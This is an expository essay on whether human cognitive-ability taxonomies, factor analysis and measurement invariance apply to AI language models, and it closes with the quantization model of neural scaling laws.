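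Pooling the generations makes the problem worse. Across all twelve models, general knowledge correlates .88 with multiplication and .90 with division, and its loading on a general factor is about .9 by the method used earlier for three tests. Yet within each generation, the models that did better at arithmetic did no better on general knowledge. The general factor in the pooled data mostly reflects release date. Sühr and colleagues suggest that correlations between real tests across models may similarly come from model size and the amount of training data.

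Differences between models can disappear even without a new generation. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters, first without reasoning and then with a setting that let them reason at length. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. Two of the models got 500 answers out of 500 right under both settings, so the study listed reasoning's effect on them as untestable. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found reasoning models close to perfect on the "strange stories", a psychological test about why characters say things that are not literally true. They made no mistakes on the stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings. Because their scores barely vary, a factor analysis of such models could hardly find a theory-of-mind factor with this test.

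When a test is too easy for everyone, psychologists and AI researchers can both write harder questions. But questions written for this year's models may be too easy within months, whereas a test for ten-year-olds will still suit ten-year-olds next year. Researchers also have to know that an ability is there before they can write harder questions to test it.

The second precondition is diverse tests, because an ability that no test requires cannot appear as a factor. Psychologists spent decades widening their range of tests. Researchers who analyse AI usually work with benchmarks, the sets of questions developers use to score their systems, which may cover only a narrow range of abilities. The ADeLe Team point out that three analyses of language models found one, two and three factors, and that the two-factor analysis relied mostly on reasoning and maths benchmarks. They attribute the disagreement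 mainly to narrow tests and changing populations. This is plausible, although the analysts' choices about how many factors to extract could also have contributed.

The ADeLe Team also see a contradiction between finding so few factors and the common observation that models are very good at some tasks and poor at others. The two are compatible if a factor is a way in which models differ rather than an ability they have. For example, a hundred abilities that all improved together from one model to the next would produce only one factor.

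### The same score by another route

Even if the same factors appear in people and in models, a score may not mean the same thing in both. Psychologists test for this with measurement invariance, which came up earlier as a condition on comparing two people. Sühr and colleagues use the formal definition that William Meredith gave in 1993:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

If the test is invariant, a person and a model with the same level of the ability have the same chance of getting any given score. In the factor model, full invariance requires both groups to have the same loading, the same spread of errors and the same starting value, which is the score expected when the ability is at zero on its scale. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. An extra unit of ability then adds the same number of points in both groups, but one group may have a higher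 starting value, so the groups' average scores are still not comparable.

Memorised answers violate both conditions. Suppose people with low, middling and high reasoning ability solve 20, 50 and 80% of a set of puzzles. A model that remembers the answers to half of the puzzles from training, and has to reason through the rest, will solve 60, 75 and 90% at the same three levels of ability. A middling model's score would therefore suggest high ability in a person. The gap between low and high ability also shrinks from 60 points to 30, so the score depends half as much on reasoning as it does in people. If the model remembered every answer, its score would not depend on reasoning at all.

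A test-taker can also lose marks by approaching a task differently. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early experiments on whether dogs can keep track of a hidden object. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that dogs lacked the ability. Later work showed that the dogs had been following the container, and other tests suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects.

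Language models have a comparable handicap in arithmetic. They read text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 is a single token, but a long number is split into several, in ways that have little to do with place value. When researchers reduce this problem, models get much better at sums with large numbers. Voudouris and colleagues also describe a case in which machines' scores overstated their ability. Image classifiers could beat people at naming objects, but their accuracy collapsed when pictures were changed in ways no person would notice, because they had relied mostly on textures and patterns.

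Direct statistical tests of invariance between people and models have mostly used personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues examined a statement about being inventive, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, which means that open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance in responses. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, or about 6% of the variance. One weakness is that this compares differences between people with random variation in one model's answers. Even among humans, variation between people and variation within one person can have different structures, as the Berlin study showed. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that invariance also failed when researchers created the variation in other ways, such as by having the model play different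 people.

For ability tests, the clearest evidence concerns languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested whether a question stays equally hard for AI models, relative to the rest of the test, when it appears in another language. It used item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict success on a question from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, 48.3% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, averaged over ten languages. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, 31.8% did. The typical shift was large enough to change a model's chance of success by about 22 percentage points on a question at the limit of its ability. Poor translations may account for some of this, and would affect human test-takers too.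 Still, if changing the language disturbs the measurement this much, we should not assume that the measurement stays the same when the test-takers are machines instead of people.

### Potemkin understanding

A human test may mislead us about a machine even if the machine has never seen the questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why short exams work for people. Nobody can check a student's judgment of every possible haiku, but people misunderstand haiku in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every poem, so one or two questions will expose it.

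Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. One interpretation is correct, and people hold only a limited set of incorrect ones. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that nobody with one of these incorrect interpretations can answer perfectly. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions about a concept allow 1,024 patterns of answers, but people only ever hold the correct interpretation or one of two incorrect ones. Two well-chosen questions are then enough to identify the people who understand the concept. If a machine could produce any of the 1,024 patterns, testing its understanding would require all ten questions. A machine that answers every keystone question correctly without having the correct interpretation has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend.

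They infer that human tests are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts as people do. Their argument doesn't support a claim that strong. Matching misunderstandings would be sufficient but aren't necessary, because a test only needs to catch every misunderstanding its takers might have, however odd. A weaker version of the worry remains, because exam writers had no reason to check that their questions would catch mistakes that people don't make.

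Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and were then asked to use the ones they had defined correctly. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a line that fitted it, and then recognised that its line did not rhyme. Overall, the models were wrong about 28% of the time when deciding whether something was an example of a concept, which the researchers report as 0.55 on a doubled scale where 1 means guessing. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one.

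Researchers had models produce examples of a concept and, in a separate query, judge whether their own output was an example of it. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. The reported scores are double these rates.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students, too, memorise definitions they cannot apply. The objection is serious because Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who give a good definition fail the same tasks. They relied on examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make. The critic expects a human failure rate below 20 to 30% but has no data either.

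Mancoridis and colleagues also tried stricter keystones, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. This only modestly raised the share of concepts on which a model could answer ten more questions correctly. But anyone who is right 90% of the time will get ten questions in a row right only 35% of the time, so failing this standard doesn't necessarily mean that a model's understanding is hollow. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates are little evidence about the models of late 2026. The experiment found a real gap between defining and using a concept, but without human results it cannot show that the gap is unique to machines.

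### IQ scores for language models

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on four of CHC's broad abilities and reported IQs between 85.0 and 121.4. The abstract states that the same models had close to zero accuracy on tests of crystallised knowledge. Reddy concludes that human categories do not apply to such systems at all.

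The scoring explains much of this. Reddy scored each response once by whether it matched the expected answer exactly, and once by whether a language model judged that it contained the right idea. A model that replies "The capital of France is Paris" when the expected answer is "Paris" gets 0 by the first method and 1 by the second. On quantitative questions, GPT-5 scored 97% with the judge and 28% with exact matching. We would expect a gap like that if the model knew the answers but wrote too much. Telling it to reply with the answer alone might well close most of the gap.

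The same explanation cannot account for the knowledge results, which run in the opposite direction. In the detailed results, every model scores 100% on exact matching but between 25 and 62% from the judge, while the abstract reports near-zero accuracy for exact matching. An answer that exactly matches the expected one must contain the right idea, so at least one of the scoring methods must have gone wrong. Reddy's printed instructions to the judge award 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers, which may be a misprint. Reddy also calls it statistically impossible for eight models to get perfect scores on 50 questions, but the calculation assumes that they had a 50% chance of getting each question right.

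The IQs are no more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest IQ, 121.4, and Gemini 3 Pro has 115.0, yet Flash did not outscore Gemini 3 Pro on any of the four abilities by either method. Turning a score into an IQ requires the average and spread of human scores on the same questions, and Reddy reports neither. These results are evidence of faulty scoring and don't help determine whether CHC fits machines.

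### Tests made for machines

Sühr and colleagues make a better case that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop tests for AI instead. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show zero, but nobody would conclude that the robot had died.

Human-like scores are weak evidence of human-like traits. On a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores on each trait are close to the middle, between about 2.9 and 3.7 in one sample. Such questionnaires include statements that are scored in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to everything will also score near the middle. A model can therefore match the human average without having the traits. A useful test of personality in models would be one that a model without personality would probably fail.

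Sühr and colleagues propose instead to define a trait that matters for AI, write questions for it, estimate from a sample of models how each question relates to the trait, and check whether the scores predict anything else. AI researchers have a great advantage over psychologists here because they can experiment on the test-taker, for example by giving every model the same preparation or by rerunning the test with the answer options in a different order. Sühr and colleagues do not offer a list of traits. They also admit that any new test must be calibrated on a defined population, and that models may change too fast for anyone to define one, so the unstable population is a problem for tests made for machines too.

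Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, do propose a list, which they call a Machine Mindprint. It has eight dimensions:

- calibration, or whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- source integrity, which is keeping evidence apart from inference and invention
- suggestibility resistance, or holding to a correct answer under pressure from the user
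- context stability, which is keeping to facts and commitments through a long exchange
- expressive alignment, or whether emotional language suits the situation without misleading anyone
- tool integrity, which is using external software properly and reporting truthfully what it returned
- drift monitoring, which tracks changes in the other dimensions after updates
- distributional grounding, which looks for signs of fabrication in the statistics of the words used

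Few of these have a place in CHC, although several would matter a good deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a system. Most are dispositions, or ways a system tends to behave, whereas CHC classifies abilities. The last two are methods of checking. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin chose the eight for their practical importance rather than deriving them from data on how models differ, so the list could supplement an ability taxonomy but not replace one.

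A test designed for AI can fail invariance, because a question that measures uncertainty in one model may measure a policy of refusing to answer in another. A questionnaire designed for machines also may not reflect how they behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested one and found that the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour.

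### Which uses survive

A defender of human categories can reply that failed invariance rules out certain comparisons with people but still allows other uses. Invariance is needed to say that a model has the fluid reasoning of an average adult, but not to say that it solved 70 of 100 induction puzzles. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on further questions of the same kind. They dispute the inference that it can also do everything else a person with that mark could do. On this view, the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues can still serve as a checklist, but a low score does not show that a piece of "cognitive machinery" is missing.

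Human tests can sometimes tell models apart too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a psychological questionnaire to eight models ten times each. Scores differed more between models than between runs of the same model, but less than they differ between people. Rewording the questions hardly changed the scores, so the models were not just reacting to familiar phrases.

Comparing models requires more than stable differences, because invariance can also fail between models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as if they were particular people. When the models were given only those people's demographic details, the loadings of 16 to 22 items differed between any two models. Ability tests are open to the same objection. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions in law and 303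 in chemistry, so extra training in law can raise a model's average considerably without making it more intelligent in general. Psychologists who find such problems between groups of people often keep the items that work in both groups and drop or adjust the others. Researchers could do the same with models if enough items remain.

The reply fails if the scores do not predict the models' own behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately consistent when the wording changed, but they did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. Categories based on such scores are of little use even for comparing models. However, these tests measured attitudes, which a model can misreport, whereas it cannot solve a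 hard puzzle by claiming that it can. Ability categories may therefore do better, but they should be kept only if they predict how models perform on new tasks.

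## The defence that ability taxonomies describe tasks, not minds

Someone can accept that g may not correspond to anything inside a person, and that AI models are a strange population to test, and still think CHC is worth using on machines. On this view, "induction" names a kind of task, and we can use the name without any theory of what goes on inside the solver. Matrix puzzles and number series belong together because both require the solver to find a rule, whether the solver is a language model or a schoolchild.

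### An ability as a threshold of difficulty

Carroll gave this view its best support. In *The Study of Cognitive Abilities*, the opening chapter of his 1993 book, he remarks that psychologists seldom say exactly what they mean by "ability". He notes that people even apply the word to objects, as when they say that a bullet has the ability to go through a three-inch wooden board. They are not describing a part of the bullet. Carroll's own definition also concerns what happens when a person meets a task. He defines abilities as the ways individuals vary in the level of difficulty up to which they succeed on a defined class of tasks, when conditions are favourable.

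Carroll had already tried the idea out on real tests in a chapter for *The Influence of Cognitive Psychology on Testing* (1987), edited by Ronning, Glover and colleagues. In a pitch test from 1919, students heard two tones and had to say whether the second was higher or lower. The tones differed by 30 cycles per second in the easiest items, which is about a semitone, and by half a cycle per second in the hardest. Guessing gives 50%, so Carroll set the threshold at 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Among about 1,100 students, the best tenth reached 75% when the tones were about 1.25 cycles per second apart, while the worst tenth needed a difference of about 20.

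A tester can find one listener's threshold without testing anybody else. Jensen said that g could never have been discovered by testing only one person, so a threshold is a much better candidate than g for a measure that could apply to a single model.

Carroll pointed out that a formula from item response theory fits this picture:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7 × a × (θ − b)))

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, c is the chance of success for someone with no ability at all, and a is how sharply the chance of success falls as items get harder. For the pitch test, c is .5. If a is 1, a listener whose ability equals the difficulty of the item will be right 75% of the time. The figure drops to 58% on an item one unit harder and rises to 92% on an item one unit easier. No term in the formula represents how the listener tells the tones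 apart.

Carroll thought that whatever makes tasks harder shows what the ability is. For pitch, the answer is simply how close the tones are. He had to look harder for it in a test that asked tenth-graders to count the blocks in drawings of piles. In some drawings, many blocks were out of sight behind others. Some piles were also regular enough for a child to multiply instead of counting one by one. Four sample items gave these percentages of correct answers:

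| | Few or no hidden blocks | Many hidden blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pile | 100% | 39% |
| Regular pile | 71% | 19% |

Hidden blocks made the most difference. Carroll concluded that the test mainly requires picturing hidden blocks and, to a lesser extent, simple arithmetic. Using only irregular piles might make it a purer test of visualisation.

This kind of analysis can also show that a test requires something other than is commonly supposed. Psychologists commonly suppose that verbal analogies measure reasoning. Carroll found that even very low scorers had a fair chance on a simple analogy, such as the one between a microscope and seeing, so they could evidently handle analogies. They failed on items such as "barren is to productivity as innocuous is to harm". He attributed this partly to harder words but mostly to more complicated rules. If every CHC ability had been analysed this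 way, a defender could say quite precisely what each one requires.

Carroll's definition of ability mentions only tasks and success, but he needed differences between people to decide which tasks belong in a class. He did not trust grouping tasks by appearance, because tests that all look spatial may require more than one ability. He wanted evidence that people who can do the harder tasks in a class can nearly always do the easier ones too. To find out whether counting hidden blocks belongs with imagining folded paper, he would have checked whether people who do well on one also tend to do well on the other.

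The order of difficulty also comes from people, and a test's place in that order could be different for models than for students. Translating school maths problems changed the relative difficulty of almost half of them for AI models, so a defender would have to check the order again instead of carrying it over.

### Rating jobs by what they call for

The American psychologist Edwin Fleishman studied abilities by having judges rate how much of each one a task requires, rather than by testing people. Each of his ability requirement scales defines an ability in words and uses familiar tasks to mark points along the scale. On a scale for written comprehension, reading a road sign might mark a low point and reading a legal contract a high one.

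O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, uses abilities based on Fleishman's work. According to Kyllonen, eight analysts rate each of more than 950 occupations on 52 abilities, judging how important each ability is to the job and what level of it the job needs. A cashier might do easy sums all day, so number facility would be important to the job but needed only at a low level. The 52 include physical strength and the senses, but the cognitive ones, such as deductive reasoning and memorisation, largely agree with CHC.

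Kyllonen takes O*NET as proof that such a framework is workable, and suggests that judges could rate machines on the same abilities. This is attractive for a project about the future of work because one vocabulary would cover both the jobs and the systems that might do them. Kyllonen wanted a list that covers everything important, with as little overlap as possible and definitions plain enough for job raters to apply. The broad abilities of CHC seemed about the right level of detail.

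Kyllonen also argues that psychologists have spent a century learning how tests go wrong. A student may fail a maths question because the diagram is confusing, which testers call construct-irrelevant variance. Teaching to the test raises the score without improving the ability. A vocabulary test used alone to measure verbal ability misses reading comprehension, which is called construct underrepresentation. The same problems can occur when testing a machine. A model that fails a geometry problem because it misreads the figure has not shown that it is bad at geometry. These lessons apply whether or not CHC is the right taxonomy.

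O*NET shows that people can rate a job's demands without examining anyone's mind. But the analysts rate jobs that people do, so their ratings do not establish that the demands would be the same for any worker. Proofreading, for example, requires selective attention because people tend to overlook errors. A program that looks up every word in a dictionary does not have this difficulty, although it misses other errors, such as "form" typed for "from".

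### What an item requires and what its scores go with

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished two things psychologists might mean by a test's validity. *Construct representation* concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people need to solve the items. *Nomothetic span* concerns how scores on the test correlate with other measures, such as school marks or scores on other tests. Carroll's finding about hidden blocks is evidence of construct representation. If he had found that good block-counters also get good marks in geometry, that would have been evidence of nomothetic span.

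CHC rests mainly on nomothetic span, since its groups come from correlations between tests. Ronning and colleagues complained in 1987 that correlational methods had dominated test development. In their view, neither factor analysis nor success in predicting outcomes gives a clear description of what people do when they succeed on a test. The defence makes a claim about what tasks require, which needs evidence of construct representation, but the century of research behind CHC consists mostly of evidence of nomothetic span.

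If two tests require the same process and people differ in it, their scores on the tests will tend to correlate. Kyllonen accordingly says that highly correlated tasks should share skills. This is a reasonable guess about people, but it can fail. Scores on vocabulary and reasoning tests correlate highly, and one explanation Kyllonen mentions is that students use reasoning to build their verbal knowledge. If so, good reasoners end up knowing more words, even though someone who already knows a word needs no reasoning to pick its synonym. The correlation would reflect how people acquired their vocabulary. Language models acquire theirs differently, so their scores on the two tests might not correlate.

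At least one CHC group also looks doubtful as a description of task demands. It combines recalling knowledge and producing new ideas in a single retrieval factor. Critics whom Kyllonen summarises think these are quite different functions, because producing ideas is central to creativity, while recalling a fact is not creative.

Cognitive psychologists have done part of the missing work by studying what makes particular tests hard. A defender of CHC can fairly use their results, but only to support the taxonomy one ability at a time, and the evidence would still come from human solvers.

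### A checklist, a description or a standard

People who defend using human taxonomies for AI differ in what they need from them. The least demanding use is as a checklist, so that testers do not forget an important area. The checklist has to be broad enough, but why each item is on it hardly matters.

CHC has a particular weakness here. By Kyllonen's criteria, a good test has reliable scores, a high loading on its factor and high correlations with other tests of the same factor. Tasks that every adult can do meet none of these criteria, so psychologists had no reason to keep them, but machines may fail at exactly these tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues fill some of the gap with questions few adults would get wrong, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or whether the refrigerator is on your left when you face the kitchen window. These sensible additions come from noticing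 what machines might lack.

A more ambitious defender holds that the taxonomy describes what tasks require of whoever attempts them. This version of the defence needs evidence about processes, and the history of AI gives some reason for caution. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, another chapter of the OECD volume, recalls that computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to reach human level at Go. The programs that succeeded at the two games used completely different approaches. To a person, both games seem to require much the same planning and foresight, but anyone who had rated them that way in 1997 would have been badly wrong about what a machine needed to play them.

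The taxonomy can also be used to stipulate a standard. A warehouse may require a robot to lift 25 kilograms because its human workers can, and the robot's lack of muscles doesn't matter. Similarly, anyone may decide to call a system AGI when it can do what an educated adult can do, and use CHC to specify what that is. Such a decision can be more or less useful, but no finding about factors or measurement invariance could refute it.

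People set different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. Burnell and colleagues would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They treat beating the median in all ten faculties as one milestone and reaching the 99th percentile in all ten as a much higher one. A system could therefore meet one standard and miss another even if everyone agreed on how it performed.

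The stipulation is all that a definition of AGI needs, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want to establish whether AI systems have the underlying narrow abilities that humans have. The claim that a model has these abilities is about the model, and it would be false if the model passed every test without using them.

Their idea of "capability contortions" depends on this stronger claim. When a model searches the web for a fact instead of recalling it, they count the search as compensation for poor memory retrieval. If only the task mattered, a correct answer found by searching would count the same as one recalled from memory. Calling the search a workaround assumes that the proper way to answer is to remember.

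Much of their worry doesn't depend on that assumption. They point out that adding more and more text to a model's input is expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. A tester could add tasks of that length to the checklist. If the model failed them, we would learn something important about what it can do, and we wouldn't have to say which part of its machinery was missing.

### Lists that do not come from individual differences

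The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues avoid one of the problems with CHC because they do not come from correlations across people. Their evidence includes experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. Some of it bears directly on how abilities divide within a single mind. For example, people with amnesia can learn a new skill while failing to retain new facts, which is good evidence that the two kinds of learning differ in humans. A factor analysis of healthy adults could easily miss this difference.

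Eight of the faculties are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and holding back a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. They say this still needs testing.

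Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems probably have processes that people lack. Language models, for example, take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. They therefore add text perception to the list, though they are unsure how it should count towards AGI. They also decline to divide memory into short-term and long-term, because those are mechanisms of the human brain. A tester should ask how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They leave speed out of the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and recommend measuring it separately.

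This comes closer than CHC to describing tasks, but Burnell and colleagues do not apply it consistently. They say they are concerned with what a system accomplishes, not how, but add that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. Two systems could answer the same logic problems correctly, one by working through the premises and the other by matching patterns. Judged by what they accomplish, both can reason, but the remark about pattern matching would normally exclude the second. Testers might tell them apart with unfamiliar problems on which pattern matching fails, but the remark would then be unnecessary, because the systems would differ in which problems they can solve.

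Half of the abilities on the list also lacked good tests. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five areas where they saw the largest gaps.

Hernández-Orallo departs further from human taxonomies. He argues that they may group essentially different things because they happen to correlate in our species, and may separate similar things because different genes or parts of the brain handle them. He presents a list of 14 abilities drawn from psychology, AI and research on animals. The list treats two abilities as separate if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Each ability has a rubric for deciding whether a task requires it.

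The results differ from CHC in places. CHC groups induction and deduction under fluid reasoning, but Hernández-Orallo gives them as an example of abilities to separate, because they could rely on different mechanisms. This criterion could separate almost any two abilities, since a system could conceivably have one without the other, such as being able to add but not subtract. Hernández-Orallo and his co-author stopped at 14 abilities partly to keep the number manageable, so the length of the list partly reflects convenience, not only the nature of the tasks.

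### When the digits stay on the page

The most serious objection to the defence is that what a task demands depends on who is doing it, and changing the list does not remove this objection. In a digit-span test, a psychologist reads out a string of digits and the test-taker repeats it. A person has to hold the digits in memory because the sounds are gone once spoken. A language model that takes the test in writing has all the digits in its input and can refer back to them while it writes the answer. It has to find and copy the digits, but it need not retain them in the way a person does.

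Several of the working-memory tasks of Hendrycks and colleagues have this form. In one, the model gets the list 10, 20, 30 and has to append 40 and then reverse it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received full marks for working memory with text. A person who hears the numbers has to store and process them at once. Kyllonen notes that, for much the same reason, repeating digits backwards seems to call on a different human ability from repeating them forwards. Because the model has the list in view, the task puts no strain on storage.

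Mental rotation gives a similar result, even though the solvers can see the same things. In one kind of spatial test, people judge whether two shapes are the same when one has been turned. Carroll cites work by James Pellegrino and Robert Kail which found that larger angles and less familiar shapes make the task harder. A program given the shapes' coordinates and the angle can rotate one shape by multiplying its coordinates by a matrix, which takes the same number of steps for 10 degrees as for 170. The angle is part of the task, but larger angles make the task harder because of how people solve it.

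A defender can reply that the digit-span example compares two different tasks. If a person has the list on paper, the task no longer tests that person's memory either. The proper response is to state the task's demand for a given interface, meaning what the solver receives, when it receives it, and what tools and notes it may use. Burnell and colleagues recommend something close to this. They observe that a history quiz tests memory only if the system cannot search the internet, and they recommend giving human participants the same tools as the machine.

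This is a good reply and will be enough for many tasks, but it leads to an odd result for digit span. If the person and the model both keep the list in view, the task doesn't test memory. If the list is removed for both, the person needs to remember it for a few seconds, while the model needs some way of storing information outside its input. Hendrycks and colleagues would count that as long-term memory storage, which is a separate domain from working memory, so the same task under equal conditions would test working memory in the person and long-term storage in the model.

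Some demands do apply to every solver. Seven random digits contain about 23 bits of information (7 × log₂ 10), and any solver that repeats them reliably must have access to those bits, whether in a brain, a notebook or the input itself. But "working memory" implies much more than this requirement, because in people it is a limited capacity that distraction disrupts. Each human detail that a defender removes from a demand makes it safer to apply to machines but less like an ability in CHC.

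A defender who restates demands for a particular interface therefore concedes that they are not properties of tasks alone. The ratings would need revising when a model gains a longer input or a new tool, even if the wording of the task stayed the same. The defender also loses most of the support that human data gave CHC. Psychologists found that digit span groups with other memory tests when people hear the digits, but that is not evidence about how to classify a rewritten version for a model. A defender who accepts all this can still rate tasks for a stated kind of solver, as the ADeLe Team do with AI, and then check whether the ratings predict success on tasks the solver has not yet tried.

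## Machine abilities as many discrete skills and their combinations

Researchers can also start from how AI models learn rather than from human abilities. Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text. They measure its progress by its loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next. The penalty is one bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it a quarter. As models get bigger and train on more text, the loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve, but particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly.

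Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns a very large number of small, separate skills, and that its smooth overall improvement with scale is the average of many sudden improvements. They call the skills quanta, after Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a number sequence. If they are right, the natural way to classify a model's abilities is to list its quanta, and none of these has to match a human ability.

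They assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, and that it learns the most useful quanta first, so a better network has every quantum a worse one has and more. They also assume that the usefulness of the quanta follows a power law, with a few needed for nearly every page of text and many needed for hardly any.

### From skill frequencies to scaling laws

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The share of predictions that need quantum *k* is then

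p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1, and a larger α means that use drops off faster along the list. Suppose that each prediction needs just one quantum, and that the loss on it is *b* before the network learns that quantum and *a* afterwards. A network with the first *n* quanta has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a quantum the network lacks. It is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) / Z beyond *n*, which is n^−α / (αZ). Therefore

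L(n) − a ≈ (b − a) / (αZ) × n^−α

Everything in front of n^−α is constant, so the excess loss, meaning the loss above the minimum that learning can reach, is proportional to n^−α.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, then a network with ten times as many parameters holds ten times as many quanta. This gives a scaling law for model size, in which the excess loss of a network with N parameters is proportional to N^−α.

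To derive how loss scales with data, suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D × p(k) that use quantum *k*. The network can learn quanta up to the *n* for which D × p(n) = τ, so *n* is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The excess loss is then proportional to D^−(α/(α+1)). The exponent α/(α+1) is smaller than α because each new quantum is rarer than the one before, so more text is needed to supply enough examples of it.

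If α = 0.4, the second quantum is used 38% as often as the first, the tenth 4% as often, and the hundredth 0.16% as often. With ten times the parameters, a network learns ten times as many quanta, and its excess loss falls to 10^−0.4, or 40%, of what it was. With ten times the data, it learns only 5.2 times as many, and its excess loss falls to 52% of what it was.

Real language models provide a rough check of the quantization model. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) quotes a formula fitted to the Chinchilla models, in which the exponent is 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.34 / 1.34, or about 0.25. That is fairly close to 0.28, though many other theories also imply that the data exponent will be somewhat smaller than the parameter exponent.

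Later work has extended this derivation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a single law in which model size and data jointly limit the number of quanta. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds a limit on which quanta a network's design can express.

### Parity puzzles

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data built to satisfy its assumptions. In a parity puzzle, a network gets a string of zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. The researchers mixed 500 such puzzles, each with its own three positions in a string of 100 digits, and added 500 more digits to indicate which puzzle to solve. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4.

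They trained networks with 10 to 500 artificial neurons on 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicted, even though it combined hundreds of sudden drops. The loss on any one puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally sooner for the more common puzzles.

One network learns many skills as if they were separate, even though they all use the same parameters. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that this happens because some skills come up more often in training than others. The parameters that help with a common skill change much faster than those that help with a rarer one, so the network nearly finishes learning the common skill before it makes much progress on the rarer one.

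### Quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues tested whether ordinary text behaves like a set of separate puzzles, even though it wasn't designed as one. They measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes.

Borrowing from genetics, they call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and polygenic if it depends on many. Completing "the capital of France is" might need a single fact. Predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists might need grammar, some physics and a sense of how the speakers talk. The derivation above treats every prediction as monogenic, but most predictions are evidently polygenic.

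Polygenic predictions also make the theory hard to refute. Any smooth curve could be the sum of many small steps, so gradual improvement does not count against the theory. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

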